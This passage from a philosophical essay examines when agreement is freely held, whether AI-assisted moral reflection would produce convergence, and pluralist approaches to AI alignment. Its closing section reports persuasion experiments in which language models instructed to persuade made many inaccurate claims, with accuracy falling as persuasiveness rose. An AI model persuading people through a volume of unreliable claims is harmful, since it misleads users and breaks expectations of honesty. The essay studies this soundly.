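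Williams's more damaging objection was that no discussion is free of power. The ability to persuade is itself a power, and a good teacher often wins over reluctant pupils by charm before they can follow her arguments. Habermas wanted to exclude only improper power, but Williams doubted that anyone could say in general, before a conversation starts, which kinds are improper.

Habermas's principle is also hard to apply in practice. It is about what people could accept, and since no actual discussion includes everybody or lasts as long as it should, somebody has to judge what they would have accepted. A dictator might sincerely conclude that his subjects would have agreed with him. Habermas's conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in actual discussions, such as a group having no chance to speak, than for certifying agreements that nobody has reached.

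### Four working tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about an agreement:

1. *Origin*: did people come to hold the view because of somebody's power over them, in a way that favoured this view over its rivals?
2. *Examination*: can the people who hold the view find out the reasons for it, compare them with the reasons against it, and judge both?
3. *Dissent*: can a person reject the view without losing her safety, livelihood or rights, and will others get to hear her reasons?
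4. *History*: would people keep the view if they learned how they came to hold it?

The origin test comes from Proast's reply to Locke, the examination test from Rawls and Habermas, the dissent test from Mill and Habermas, and the history test from Williams. An agreement is free if it is sincere and passes all four tests. Freedom is a matter of degree and depends on the situation of most of the people who agree, so a few bullied believers would not make a whole country's agreement unfree.

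A person can examine a belief without working through every argument herself. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a medical study. But the studies are public, and many researchers with different interests have tried to find fault with them. A smoker can learn this and ask a second doctor if she distrusts the first.

### Five societies that agree

Imagine five societies in which 99 percent of adults profess the same comprehensive doctrine and most of them mean it. They differ only in why they agree:

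| Why people agree | Origin | Examination | Dissent | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heresy laws | Fails | Fails | Fails | Uncertain |
| An argument that everyone can check | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One trusted adviser whom nobody can check | Uncertain | Fails | Safe, but has little effect | Probably passes |
| The social cost of dissent | Mostly fails | Partly passes | Fails | Uncertain |
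| Dissenters had fewer descendants | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |

The society with heresy laws is the kind Rawls had in mind. Its citizens may be entirely sincere, since the courts punished the last open heretics in their great-grandparents' time. They can read the official arguments but not the replies. A believer who learned this history would lose an important reason for confidence, because she could no longer assume that nobody had good objections just because she hadn't heard any. She might still keep her faith for other reasons, so the result of the history test is uncertain.

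In the second society, someone published an argument for the doctrine two hundred years ago. The argument starts from premises that almost everyone accepted on reflection, and it is short enough for a school-leaver to follow. Critics attacked it for decades, but most of them eventually changed their minds. Supporters of a long reflection hope for this kind of free agreement. The agreement could still decay into what Mill called a dead dogma if people stopped checking the argument and editors stopped printing objections.

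The third society relies on an adviser, which might be a person, a council or a machine. The adviser has given excellent advice on medicine and the economy for fifty years, and people believed it when it told them which moral doctrine was true. Nobody can follow its reasoning, and no second adviser is good enough to check it. Trusting an expert is often sensible, but the adviser's record in medicine is only indirect evidence that it is right about ethics. When a doctor predicts that a rash will clear up in a week, the patient can see whether it does, but nobody can check moral advice without already knowing some of the answers.

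This society is also dominated, in Pettit's sense, even if the adviser is honest, because nothing would have stopped the adviser from recommending a different doctrine, and most people would have accepted it. Dissenters are safe, but when one speaks up, her neighbours ask the adviser, hear that she is mistaken, and think no more about it.

In the fourth society there are no heresy laws, but a known dissenter loses friends, customers and any prospect of marrying well. People can examine the reasons in private, because the books are in the library, but they cannot find out how many others have doubts. Suppose that 30 people in a village of 100 privately reject the doctrine, and that each will admit it only after five others have. Nobody speaks, and every villager believes that all the others accept the doctrine. If five strangers who openly rejected it moved in, all 30 would soon do the same.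 The villagers' beliefs would not have changed, but they would no longer appear unanimous. Outward agreement in a society like this is therefore poor evidence of what people think.

Believers in the fifth society had more children than dissenters did, and nobody suffered for disagreeing. Suppose the two groups began equal in size, believing couples averaged 2.4 children and dissenting couples 1.6, and everyone married within their own group and kept their parents' opinion. The ratio of believers to dissenters would grow by half in each generation, without argument changing anyone's mind. After five generations, believers would be 88 percent of the population, and after twelve, more than 99 percent.

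This last agreement passes all four tests as long as the children really were free to change their minds. Learning about the birth rates removes the support that near-unanimity seemed to give the doctrine, because almost everyone would now reject the doctrine if the rates had been reversed. It still gives a believer no reason to think the doctrine is false. An agreement can therefore be free and still be worthless as evidence that people have discovered the truth. This agreement would fail the origin test if the government had arranged the outcome, for instance by denying dissenters family housing. An agreement that somebody brought about by designing new minds to hold the doctrine would also fail that test.

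### Where the tests conflict

The origin and history tests give different results for the fined Quaker. His belief began with a penalty aimed only at his side, but it survives his knowing about the penalty. The history test is less reliable, because a doctrine may include a flattering account of its own past. Proast, for example, argued that the true religion is no less true when force drove a man to consider it, just as God accepts obedience no less when he has brought it about by afflicting someone. A person who believes this can learn about every fine and prison sentence in her church's history and see God's kindness in all of them. People therefore pass the history test more easily the more thoroughly they have absorbed such a doctrine.

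The history test is also too easy for the society with the trusted adviser to pass. Its members know they hold their doctrine because the adviser recommended it, and they consider that an excellent reason. Only the examination test reveals the problem. Believers' own reactions to their history are therefore unreliable when they have no independent way of judging the source of their beliefs.

The dissent test can conflict with other people's freedom. In the society where dissent carries a social penalty, a baker's customers leave him after he criticizes the doctrine. Each of them has a right to buy bread elsewhere, and a law that made them stay would itself be coercive. Mill accepted that people may avoid someone whose opinions they dislike. So dissent can't be free of all penalties, and the test requires only that a dissenter keep her safety, her rights and some way to earn a living. Where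 to draw the line is a matter of judgment. A baker is still safe if he loses a few customers, but not if no shop in the country will supply him.

When the results are mixed, it seems best to give examination and dissent the most weight. An outsider can observe whether rival books are on sale and what happens to people who recommend them, without guessing what anyone would think after learning some history. These two conditions also let people correct the effects of a bad origin. If the country with heresy laws repealed them, printed the banned books and left dissenters alone, its people would still hold an opinion that the courts had chosen for their ancestors. After a few generations of real argument, though, it would be strange to still call their agreement forced. A free agreement can also become forced if the people who reached it begin punishing those who change their minds, as the Puritans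 of Massachusetts did.

But examination and dissent are not enough. The woman whose schools taught one doctrine for a century can read and say what she likes, and her training may still prevent her from taking any objection seriously. The origin test is needed for people like her, though it is the hardest to apply. One useful sign is whether her teachers ever presented a rival view as its supporters would, or only as a list of errors.

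### Whether private power can oppress

Only the first of the five societies has an oppressive state, but agreement is also unfree in those where people suffer socially for dissenting or where nobody can check the adviser. If private pressure could keep a civilization united, Rawls would have been wrong that unity requires state oppression, but this would not show that a civilization could agree freely.

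States have powers that private people normally lack. They can imprison and kill, and few people can escape them. An atheist who loses her job at a religious firm can usually find another, whereas one whom the law condemns has to leave the country. But where one company employs everybody, or all employers share one blacklist, dismissal can have most of the effects of banishment. Proast thought that parents, masters and tutors shared the sovereign's right to use force for true religion, though to a lesser degree, and a seventeenth-century apprentice probably feared his master more than he feared the king.

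People with technical power may be able to suppress dissent without punishing anyone. Suppose a company runs the software that chooses what most people read. It could allow every dissenting essay to appear but show each one to almost nobody. The writers would be safe, and a visitor looking for censorship would find none. The dissent test therefore covers both whether a dissenter is safe and whether others get to hear her reasons. If the company's owners can adjust the software as they please, they dominate its readers in Pettit's sense, even if they never favour a doctrine.

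People can be unfree even when nobody is in charge. Habermas argued that, without anyone noticing, money and bureaucracy can take over parts of life that people used to settle by talking to one another. A newspaper that drops columnists who lose it subscribers may end up printing only one opinion, even though no editor set out to suppress the others. Aytac describes a related idea, impersonal domination, in which markets, social norms or cultural patterns make people unfree although no particular person holds the power.

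Philosophers disagree about whether to call this oppression, since nobody is doing the oppressing. The lack of an oppressor does little to make the agreement free, because readers cannot examine an objection they never come across. But the problem is harder to remedy, because people under a censor know whom to blame and can demand his removal, while the newspaper's readers may not suspect that anything is missing.

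## Whether reflection with AI help would bring people to agree

The question of whether people agree freely arises only if they agree. Rawls expected the burdens of judgment to keep people disagreeing, but he was thinking of people with ordinary brains and a few decades to think. Advanced AI might remove many of the mistakes that now cause disagreement. That would produce a shared view of what is good only if people disagreed little once those mistakes were gone.

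### The case for expecting agreement

Some moral disputes, like the earlier one about euthanasia, are disagreements about facts. Suppose a cook boils lobsters alive and his sister calls it cruel. Both think it wrong to cause an animal great pain to save a minute's work, but they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. Better neuroscience could end their quarrel without changing either person's values.

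Other disagreements arise because someone has reasoned badly from principles both sides accept. Forethought's essay on WAM-convergence describes some of these errors as "transparent", meaning that the person making them would recognise them once someone pointed them out. A hospital manager might say that every patient's life counts equally, yet spend £2 million for each life saved in one ward and £200,000 in another. Moving £2 million from the first ward to the second would save ten lives and lose one. He would probably change the budget once he saw this, because he already accepts the principle.

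AI systems could look for both kinds of mistake in far more places than people can. If Bostrom is right that human brains are barely suited to philosophy, current disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence about what better thinkers would conclude. In chess, strong programs disagree about the best move much less than beginners do.

But the rules of chess define what counts as winning, so programmers can tell when a program has improved. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse says that it is much easier to train a system in a skill when there is plenty of uncontroversial data about right answers, and that people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly finds no principled reason to expect systems that do well on checkable tasks to do well on disputes about migration or bioethics.

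Engineers might overcome that problem, but some disputes would remain even with an excellent adviser. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that people who disagree about values may disagree partly about which facts matter. Suppose the cook and his sister both learn that a lobster's reaction to hot water is much simpler than human pain. They could still disagree about the lobsters, because he may think such a reaction is too simple to matter and she may think it matters a great deal.

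In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths. He also argued that the best versions of three rival theories, descended from Kant, the social contract and utilitarianism, support the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

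Parfit's condition rules out influences that distort moral judgment. Self-interest is plainly one of these, and one can often detect it without pointing to the disagreement itself, for instance when a factory owner concludes that pollution is harmless. But if a follower of Parfit treated every lasting disagreement as proof that someone's judgment was distorted, Parfit's claim would be trivial, as Rawls's would be if "reasonable" meant "tolerant of disagreement".

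In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, meaning fully informed and with desires that fit together. He expected fully rational people to want the same things for anyone in the same circumstances. His evidence was that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, as it did over slavery, and that many of those who still disagree have taken their views from an authority instead of discussing them freely.

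David Sobel replied in 1999 that Smith had given no good reason to expect fully rational people to want the same things. Two people could know all the facts and each have desires that fit together perfectly, though one cares most about achievement and the other about rest. Neither has made a mistake that an adviser could point out. To say that one of them must be less rational than she seems, Smith would need an account of rationality that went well beyond knowledge and consistency. The history of slavery doesn't provide one, and it is mixed evidence for the power of argument, since navies and armies also helped end slavery.

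### The burdens of judgment with AI help

AI could probably help most with conflicting evidence, one of Rawls's six burdens. The two voters who draw opposite conclusions from the homicide figures could use AI to separate the effect of executions from those of policing, poverty and age, drawing on far more records than any criminologist could read. The records might still be too poor to settle the question, because nobody can rerun the last fifty years without executions. Even then, the voters could agree on how uncertain they should be.

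AI could also help with vague concepts. In the case of the man on the ventilator, a system could replace the word "dead" with two descriptions, one of his brain and one of his heartbeat. The surgeon and the sister would find that they accept both. They might still disagree about whether to take his kidneys, because one of them gives more weight to the patients who need a transplant. So resolving a dispute about words sometimes exposes a dispute about how much weight to give different considerations.

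Disputes about how much each consideration should count are harder to reduce. The two doctors who disagree about assisted dying already expect the same effects from the law, so better predictions wouldn't help them agree. An AI system could ask each doctor how many patients' wishes would have to be honoured to outweigh one death under pressure, and then show her where her other judgments conflict with that ratio. If one doctor settled on ten and the other on a thousand, both could become consistent and still vote differently.

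A good forecast also wouldn't settle the father's choice between his daughter's fees and mosquito nets. It might make his choice more painful, because he could no longer hope that the nets wouldn't work.

Reflection with AI help might or might not resolve disagreements that come from differences in experience. A convincing simulation might show the retired police officer what it is like to be searched eleven times as a teenager, and show the teacher what it is like to find the knives. Both would probably become more moderate. But Sobel argued in an earlier paper (1994) that nobody can have full first-hand knowledge of every life she might lead, because having lived some lives changes how others would feel. For example, a person who has simulated fifty careers can't know what it is like to have only ever wanted to be a farmer.

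In the longer run, AI might make this burden heavier. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people would stay much as they are, others would enhance their bodies and brains, and others would copy their minds into computers and then alter themselves in many different ways. People might also rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. They could then differ more than the police officer and the teacher, who at least have the same kinds of senses and emotions and live for about as long.

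The last burden is that no society has room for every value. Wealth and automation would relieve many present conflicts between values. If machines ran the shops, families could have a shared day of rest and people could still shop. But people with vast resources would attempt projects that are now impossible, and some of those projects would exclude each other. One group might want to leave the planets untouched while another wanted to turn them into computers.

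AI could affect both rates in the earlier model of dissent. Better arguments would win over more of those who reject the majority's doctrine, raising *w*. But an AI that gave a believer's daughter the best case against her parents' faith would raise *n*. Which rate rose more would depend on whether the better arguments favoured one doctrine, and the convenience of an AI adviser is not evidence either way.

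### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is weak evidence about the future, because those goods are useful for almost any purpose. A *hedonist* thinks a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and a *preference-satisfaction* theorist thinks it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Both would vaccinate a child against measles, though neither thinks health is good in itself.

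With more powerful technology, the hedonist and the preference theorist would want increasingly different things. The hedonist might eventually aim for uniform bliss in minds with hardly any preferences to satisfy, which the preference theorist would regard as the loss of nearly everything valuable. Forethought's essay describes people with two such views who each list improvements in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but at some point they diverge, and the next step on one list would rule out the best future according to the other.

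Some present agreement also results from pressure by neighbours or other countries. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. If such pressure accounts for much of today's agreement, a civilization of secure and self-sufficient people might agree less than people do now.

The apparent moral progress of the last few centuries seems more encouraging, but modern people acquired their standards from the same history they are judging, so it is not surprising that they approve of its direction. The World Values Survey finds that societies tend to become more secular and value self-expression more as they grow richer, but countries may not be converging. Forethought cites a 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev which found that, over forty years, Western countries had moved away from the rest of the world on matters such as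 divorce and homosexuality, though Moorhouse and MacAskill say they had not vetted it.

Past progress also depended heavily on people who could speak up for themselves through protests, strikes and votes. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, whether or not it is bad for them. Someone would have to notice such wrongs without the victims pointing them out.

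MacAskill and Moorhouse posted a summary of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) on an online forum, where a reader called OscarD challenged this part of their case. He suggested that as people become richer and happier, and fewer of them suffer abuse as children, more will have the time and emotional capacity to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that for the very rich, thinking about ethics still competes with other leisure activities. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of an assumed income of $800 billion. This is decent evidence that wealth alone does not make people generous, but weaker evidence about OscarD's suggestion, because few billionaires sought wealth to have time to think about ethics.

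### Reflection as a random walk

People may also agree now because they have done so little moral reflection. Forethought compares this to two people walking from the same spot. After 10 metres they must still be close together, but after 100 miles in slightly different directions they will be far apart. If moral reflection resembles walking at random from nearby starting points, more of it will separate people.

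A footnote to Forethought's essay represents each person's view as a point on a plane that moves by independent random steps (Brownian motion). The expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between two people is √2 times as large. Someone who reflects for 10,000 years would therefore end up about ten times as far from her starting point as someone who reflects for 100 years. OscarD objected that nothing justifies using two dimensions. Moorhouse admitted that he chose two to suit the diagram, and added that people would separate faster in higher dimensions.

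The assumption that nothing pulls the walkers together matters more than the number of dimensions. If each generation's answer to a single moral question moves one step left or right at random, a typical answer will be 10 steps from the start after 100 generations and 100 steps after 10,000. If argument also removes a tenth of the distance between each answer and the correct one in every generation, the typical distance from the correct answer settles at about 2.3 steps and does not grow with further reflection.

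The random walk illustrates what would happen if good arguments had no overall tendency to favour one answer, but it gives no reason to believe that they have none. Moorhouse and MacAskill say only that reflection might be "at least partially" random, and even a weak pull towards one answer is enough to stop people drifting apart indefinitely. But a weak pull may not be enough for WAM-convergence if being 2.3 steps from the right answer means losing most of what is valuable.

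OscarD proposed something that could supply a pull. He wrote that most people do no more than polite society asks of them, but a few actively look for the truth about ethics and gradually influence the rest, as a slow and steady tug can turn an oil tanker. This influence would bring people together only if it were stronger on those who are further from the truth. If it shifted everyone's views equally in the same direction, people would remain as far apart as before, and society might improve for centuries without agreeing any more than it did.

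Moorhouse replied that the truth-seekers would win only if their views were also the most persuasive, and that false views might spread better even among people who reason well. OscarD answered that true views needn't be catchier than false ones. As long as truth and catchiness were unrelated, there would still be some push towards the truth. He worried only that the two might conflict, perhaps because the truth is complicated and people prefer simple ideas. His answer is reasonable as long as the truth-seekers' views move in roughly the same direction, which assumes that there is a truth for them to find.

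### If there is a moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, because everyone would be looking for the same thing. They still doubt that people would act on what they found, because they expect the correct view to strike most people as very strange. It might imply, for instance, that replacing all human families with simple minds in constant bliss would be an improvement.

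Philosophers disagree about whether someone can believe that an act is wrong without feeling any reluctance to do it. *Externalists* think this is possible. If they are right, a whole society could believe the strange moral truth and ignore it, as many people now ignore what they believe they owe to charity. *Internalists* think that a moral belief always brings some motivation. If so, people who suspected where an argument was leading might refuse to hear its conclusion.

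People could also decide in advance how far they were willing to reflect. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken, and citizens might choose their AI advisers in the same way. Forethought's essay gives the example of a man buying his partner a birthday present. He may suspect that after countless years of reflection he would see no reason to favour her over a stranger, but he is unlikely to cancel the present. His wiser self could try to explain, but he might lack the concepts to understand, as a Sumerian priest would if told about online privacy.

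This part of the case relies on a guess that the moral truth is far from what people now want. Moorhouse and MacAskill also concede in a footnote that, on strong forms of moral realism, people might come to want to do whatever is best as they reflect. And people have come to accept moral ideas that their ancestors would have found absurd, such as the idea that a peasant's vote should count as much as a duke's. These changes usually took several generations, but the long reflection would allow for that.

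The argument about motivation is also less relevant to Rawls's question than to theirs. If the members of a society all believed one doctrine about the good but were too selfish to follow it, the society would fail the test of WAM-convergence even though its members agreed.

### If there is no moral truth

Suppose instead that no moral facts exist apart from what people value. On the simplest version of this view, called *subjectivism*, one outcome is better than another for a person if she prefers it. People's preferences plainly differ, if only because each person favors her own survival. A more sophisticated version appeals to what a person would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. People might then agree if their ideal processes led them to the same preferences.

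Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection with AI help would bring people to agree, because ethics has many *free parameters*, questions that a general theory leaves open and that a person must settle before applying it. They imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians and so want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. To aim for the same future, the two must also agree on what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best.

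The two can share a doctrine and still each regard the other's ideal future as almost worthless. Suppose she thinks the best experience is calm absorption, like listening to music, and he thinks it is elation, like reaching a summit. They have a hundred computers on which to run happy minds. By her measure, a computer full of absorbed minds is worth 100 units and a computer full of elated minds is worth 1. His values are the reverse. If she controls all the computers, he gets 1 percent of what he hoped for. If they take fifty each, both get 50.5 percent.

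They can't settle the matter by looking more closely at pleasure. In an earlier book, *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit noted that satisfying a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality. Forethought's essay argues against defining a pleasant experience as one that a creature is drawn to, which would make the best experience the one with the strongest attraction. It argues that people value some experiences that don't attract them in this way, such as sad films and exhausting exercise, and that addicts are strongly drawn to things they don't value.

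The process of reflection also leaves choices open. Someone whose principle conflicts with her judgment about a case must give one of them up, and the method of reflective equilibrium doesn't settle which. One person may give up many intuitions to keep a simple theory, while another gives up the theory. They may also hear arguments in a different order, or differ in how far they are willing to move from their initial views.

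Some evidence that procedure matters comes from AI systems. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had language models debate who was to blame in moral disputes and recorded the values they cited. These values grew more alike when the verdicts did. The rules of the debate also affected the verdicts, as the title indicates. The findings may not apply to people, and the shared values may have followed from the shared verdicts instead of causing them. Still, anyone planning to adopt the result of a moral debate between AI systems would first have to choose the rules, and that choice could affect the result.

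Some early readers of Forethought's essay said that, after reflection, they would want other people, especially those who resemble them, to get what they want. The essay counts this as a real reason to expect agreement even if there are no moral facts. But it warns that a person's reflective self may be extremely different from her present self and from everyone else's reflective self. It compares her present self to a six-year-old who is sure that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

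### How much agreement the argument rules out

The two utilitarians show that WAM-convergence is much stricter than the agreement Rawls had in mind. In his sense, a country in which everyone was a utilitarian would be united on one doctrine, even if its citizens argued constantly about the best size of brain or about absorption and elation. The argument from free parameters therefore gives strong reasons to doubt WAM-convergence but much weaker reasons to doubt that people would come to share a comprehensive doctrine.

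It also depends on how precise the target is. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most of the value humanity could achieve lies in a narrow range of possible futures, so a small disagreement is enough to lose most of it. Someone who thinks that any peaceful, happy and varied civilization would be nearly as good as possible can accept every point about free parameters without worrying. Her view also makes agreement easier, because people can leave most of the details open.

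A contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether to aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a crew looking for a small island. The contributor preferred to compare society to a ship already moving through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve it so that it reliably reaches better ones. He pointed out that, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's own account, people who aim for the island will probably miss it. He thought people could work together for a long time on improvements that most of them recognise, without first agreeing where to end up. They would still reach the point where the two lists diverge, but perhaps in a much better position to deal with it.

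Moorhouse and MacAskill are less pessimistic than their argument might suggest. They describe three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, or many beings of all these kinds converge. They think the second has become less plausible, because shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to a narrow target. Only something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, could do that, and it would probably guide aliens as well. They recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were possible, because efforts would achieve far more if it were.

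The result for Rawls is mixed. If moral realism is true and good arguments sway people even modestly, people with AI help could come to share a doctrine, though perhaps not its details or the will to act on it. If nothing draws them toward agreement, more time to think will probably divide them further. Nobody knows which is the case, and centuries of reflection would be one way to find out.

### Selection through saving and fertility

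A view can also spread without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future have a reason to save instead of spending, because their money will eventually help more people. They may also have more children. Forethought's essay calls this *asymmetric growth*, and it needs neither persuasion nor coercion.

Saving could work quickly by the standards of the long reflection. Suppose patient people own 1 percent of the world's wealth, and that it grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 percent. They would own half the world's wealth after about 160 years and 99 percent after about 320. This would give them most of the power, so their view would count as "widespread" under the definition of WAM-convergence, even though everyone else, possibly most of the population, might still disagree with it.

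Even a large advantage in births does not make a view nearly unanimous unless children rarely abandon their parents' opinions. In the earlier example, larger families eventually made believers nearly the whole population. If the birth rates are the same but a tenth of believers' children leave in each generation and no dissenters' children join, dissenters settle at about 30 percent of the population. If only one in a hundred believers' children leaves, dissenters settle at about 3 percent.

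This kind of growth also doesn't favour the truth. Patient people might be serving a mistaken ideology, or might want their own pleasures to last longer. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it may be right to care less about the distant future, in which case selection would favour a mistaken view. And if people make the most important decisions soon, patient savers won't have had time to become rich.

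### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in *partial* convergence. They suppose that some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to hold the correct view and want to act on it. These people could then bargain with everyone else. Ord calls this kind of exchange *moral trade*. For example, someone who cares about litter could agree to start recycling if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops dropping litter, and both would think the world had improved.

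Trade works best when people want different things. In the forum summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine environmentalists, who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, and utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could have the Earth while the utilitarians had the distant galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups can sometimes share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

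Trade works badly when two people want similar but different things and each wants as much as possible. The two utilitarians with their hundred computers can do no better than about half each, unless they find an experience that both rate highly. In Forethought's example, two people who value worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people who become immensely rich will increasingly resemble the two utilitarians, because they will already have satisfied the wishes that limited wealth can satisfy.

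Power also has to be spread widely enough for the correct views to be represented. If one person in a hundred held the correct view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have a 90 percent chance of including no one who held it. A majority could also forbid something that a minority valued above everything else, even if the majority would lose very little by allowing it.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover handed over his property. If threats were carried out with 1 percent of all resources, and bad things counted no more than good ones, the value of the future would fall by only 2 percentage points. If bad things counted a hundred times as much, that 1 percent would outweigh everything good. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system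 able to prevent such threats.

MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 percent of the best it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 percent. For people who don't want their descendants to suppress one another, trade has the great advantage that nobody has to give up a doctrine. But the terms of a trade, as Rawls observed about truces, depend on how much power each side has when they bargain.

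### Overlapping consensus for AI

Some researchers have tried to reduce how much people need to agree on how AI systems should behave. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, applies Rawls's ideas to this problem. It argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could fairly accept, not to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines.

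Gabriel was agnostic about whether a long reflection with AI help would advance moral philosophy. But he argued that even people who had found the truth would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building their doctrine into a powerful technology could lead to domination. He took this expectation from Rawls, so it isn't independent evidence that people would go on disagreeing. His point about domination depends less on that expectation, since the builders would be acting before they knew whether they could persuade others.

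Human rights were his main candidate for a global overlapping consensus. People support them for different reasons, such as the beliefs that life is sacred, that states owe these rights to citizens or that they reduce suffering, and scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the most widely supported rights, such as protection from violence, mostly specify what an AI system should not do. Rights to health care or education would give it more guidance but have less support.

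Gabriel also considered published codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 documents found that they were converging on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. It also found that the documents differed on what these words meant, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that it might be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus.

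Later work has moved away from looking for one set of principles. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticised researchers for ignoring deep and persistent disagreement by writing as if humanity had a single "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would jointly want if they knew more and thought better. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which has Gabriel among its many co-authors, proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together without imposing one vision of a good life. Under this proposal, systems would record why people value things as well as how they rank them. A record that one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the opposite makes their dispute look like a difference in taste. If it also included their reasons, such as finding the truth or protecting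 people's dignity, a negotiator could use those reasons to look for an agreement. The proposal is still mostly theoretical, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of approaches.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) surveys several designs that need still less agreement. Under *Overton pluralism*, a model asked about euthanasia would set out the whole range of defensible answers. Under *distributional pluralism*, its answers would match the spread of opinion in a chosen population, so if 60 percent of those people approved of euthanasia, about 60 percent of the model's answers would be in favor. A third design connects a general model to smaller ones that each represent a particular community. Each design requires somebody to decide in advance which answers are defensible, which population to copy or which communities get a model.

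A more modest aim is for people to agree about what divides them, which *The Deliberative Deficit* calls *meta-consensus*. The two doctors would reach it if each could explain that the other expects the same effects from the law but gives more weight to a different one. They would then know that neither was ignorant or dishonest, which is much of what Rawls asked of reasonable citizens. AI could plausibly help them reach this understanding even if it couldn't bring them to vote the same way.

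AI systems might also have to agree. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers what Rawls's theory would imply if AI systems had a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of the good, the two powers by which he defined a person in politics. If they did, an overlapping consensus among humans alone would leave out some citizens, whose doctrines might be further apart than any that humans hold.

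The more immediate difficulty is that people may mistake an AI system's answer for a consensus. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help people work towards a wide reflective equilibrium by comparing far more principles and cases than any philosopher could. But it warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people's judgments fall into several clusters with incompatible values. If half of a population thinks an act is required and half thinks it is forbidden, an answer that calls it optional matches nobody's view.

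## Whether beliefs formed with AI advice are freely held

If people came to agree about what is good after years of talking to AI systems, their agreement would be free only if it also passed the tests of origin, examination, dissent and history. No study measures decades of moral reflection, with AI or without it. Researchers have mostly studied single conversations about British politics that last a few minutes, and the longest follow-up came about ten months later. These experiments still give some idea of why people change their minds when an AI system argues with them and what they fail to notice.

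### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, people moved about 9 points further than a control group that had no such conversation.

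These experiments give little support to the common fear that an AI system will manipulate people by studying each person and exploiting her weaknesses. Telling the models about a person's opinions, and in some conditions her age, gender and politics, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Instructions to appeal to her moral values worked less well than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction.

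Many of the facts were wrong, which makes it harder to see this as the better argument winning, as Habermas wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 percent when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, a model made about 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate, so a person would have read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

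People changed their views more when they read more claims, whether or not the claims were true. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded them. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is a worse sign for freedom than it may seem because, like the peasants whose priests would have defended the landlords in any case, people who respond to the number of claims would probably have changed their views about as much if more of the claims had been wrong.

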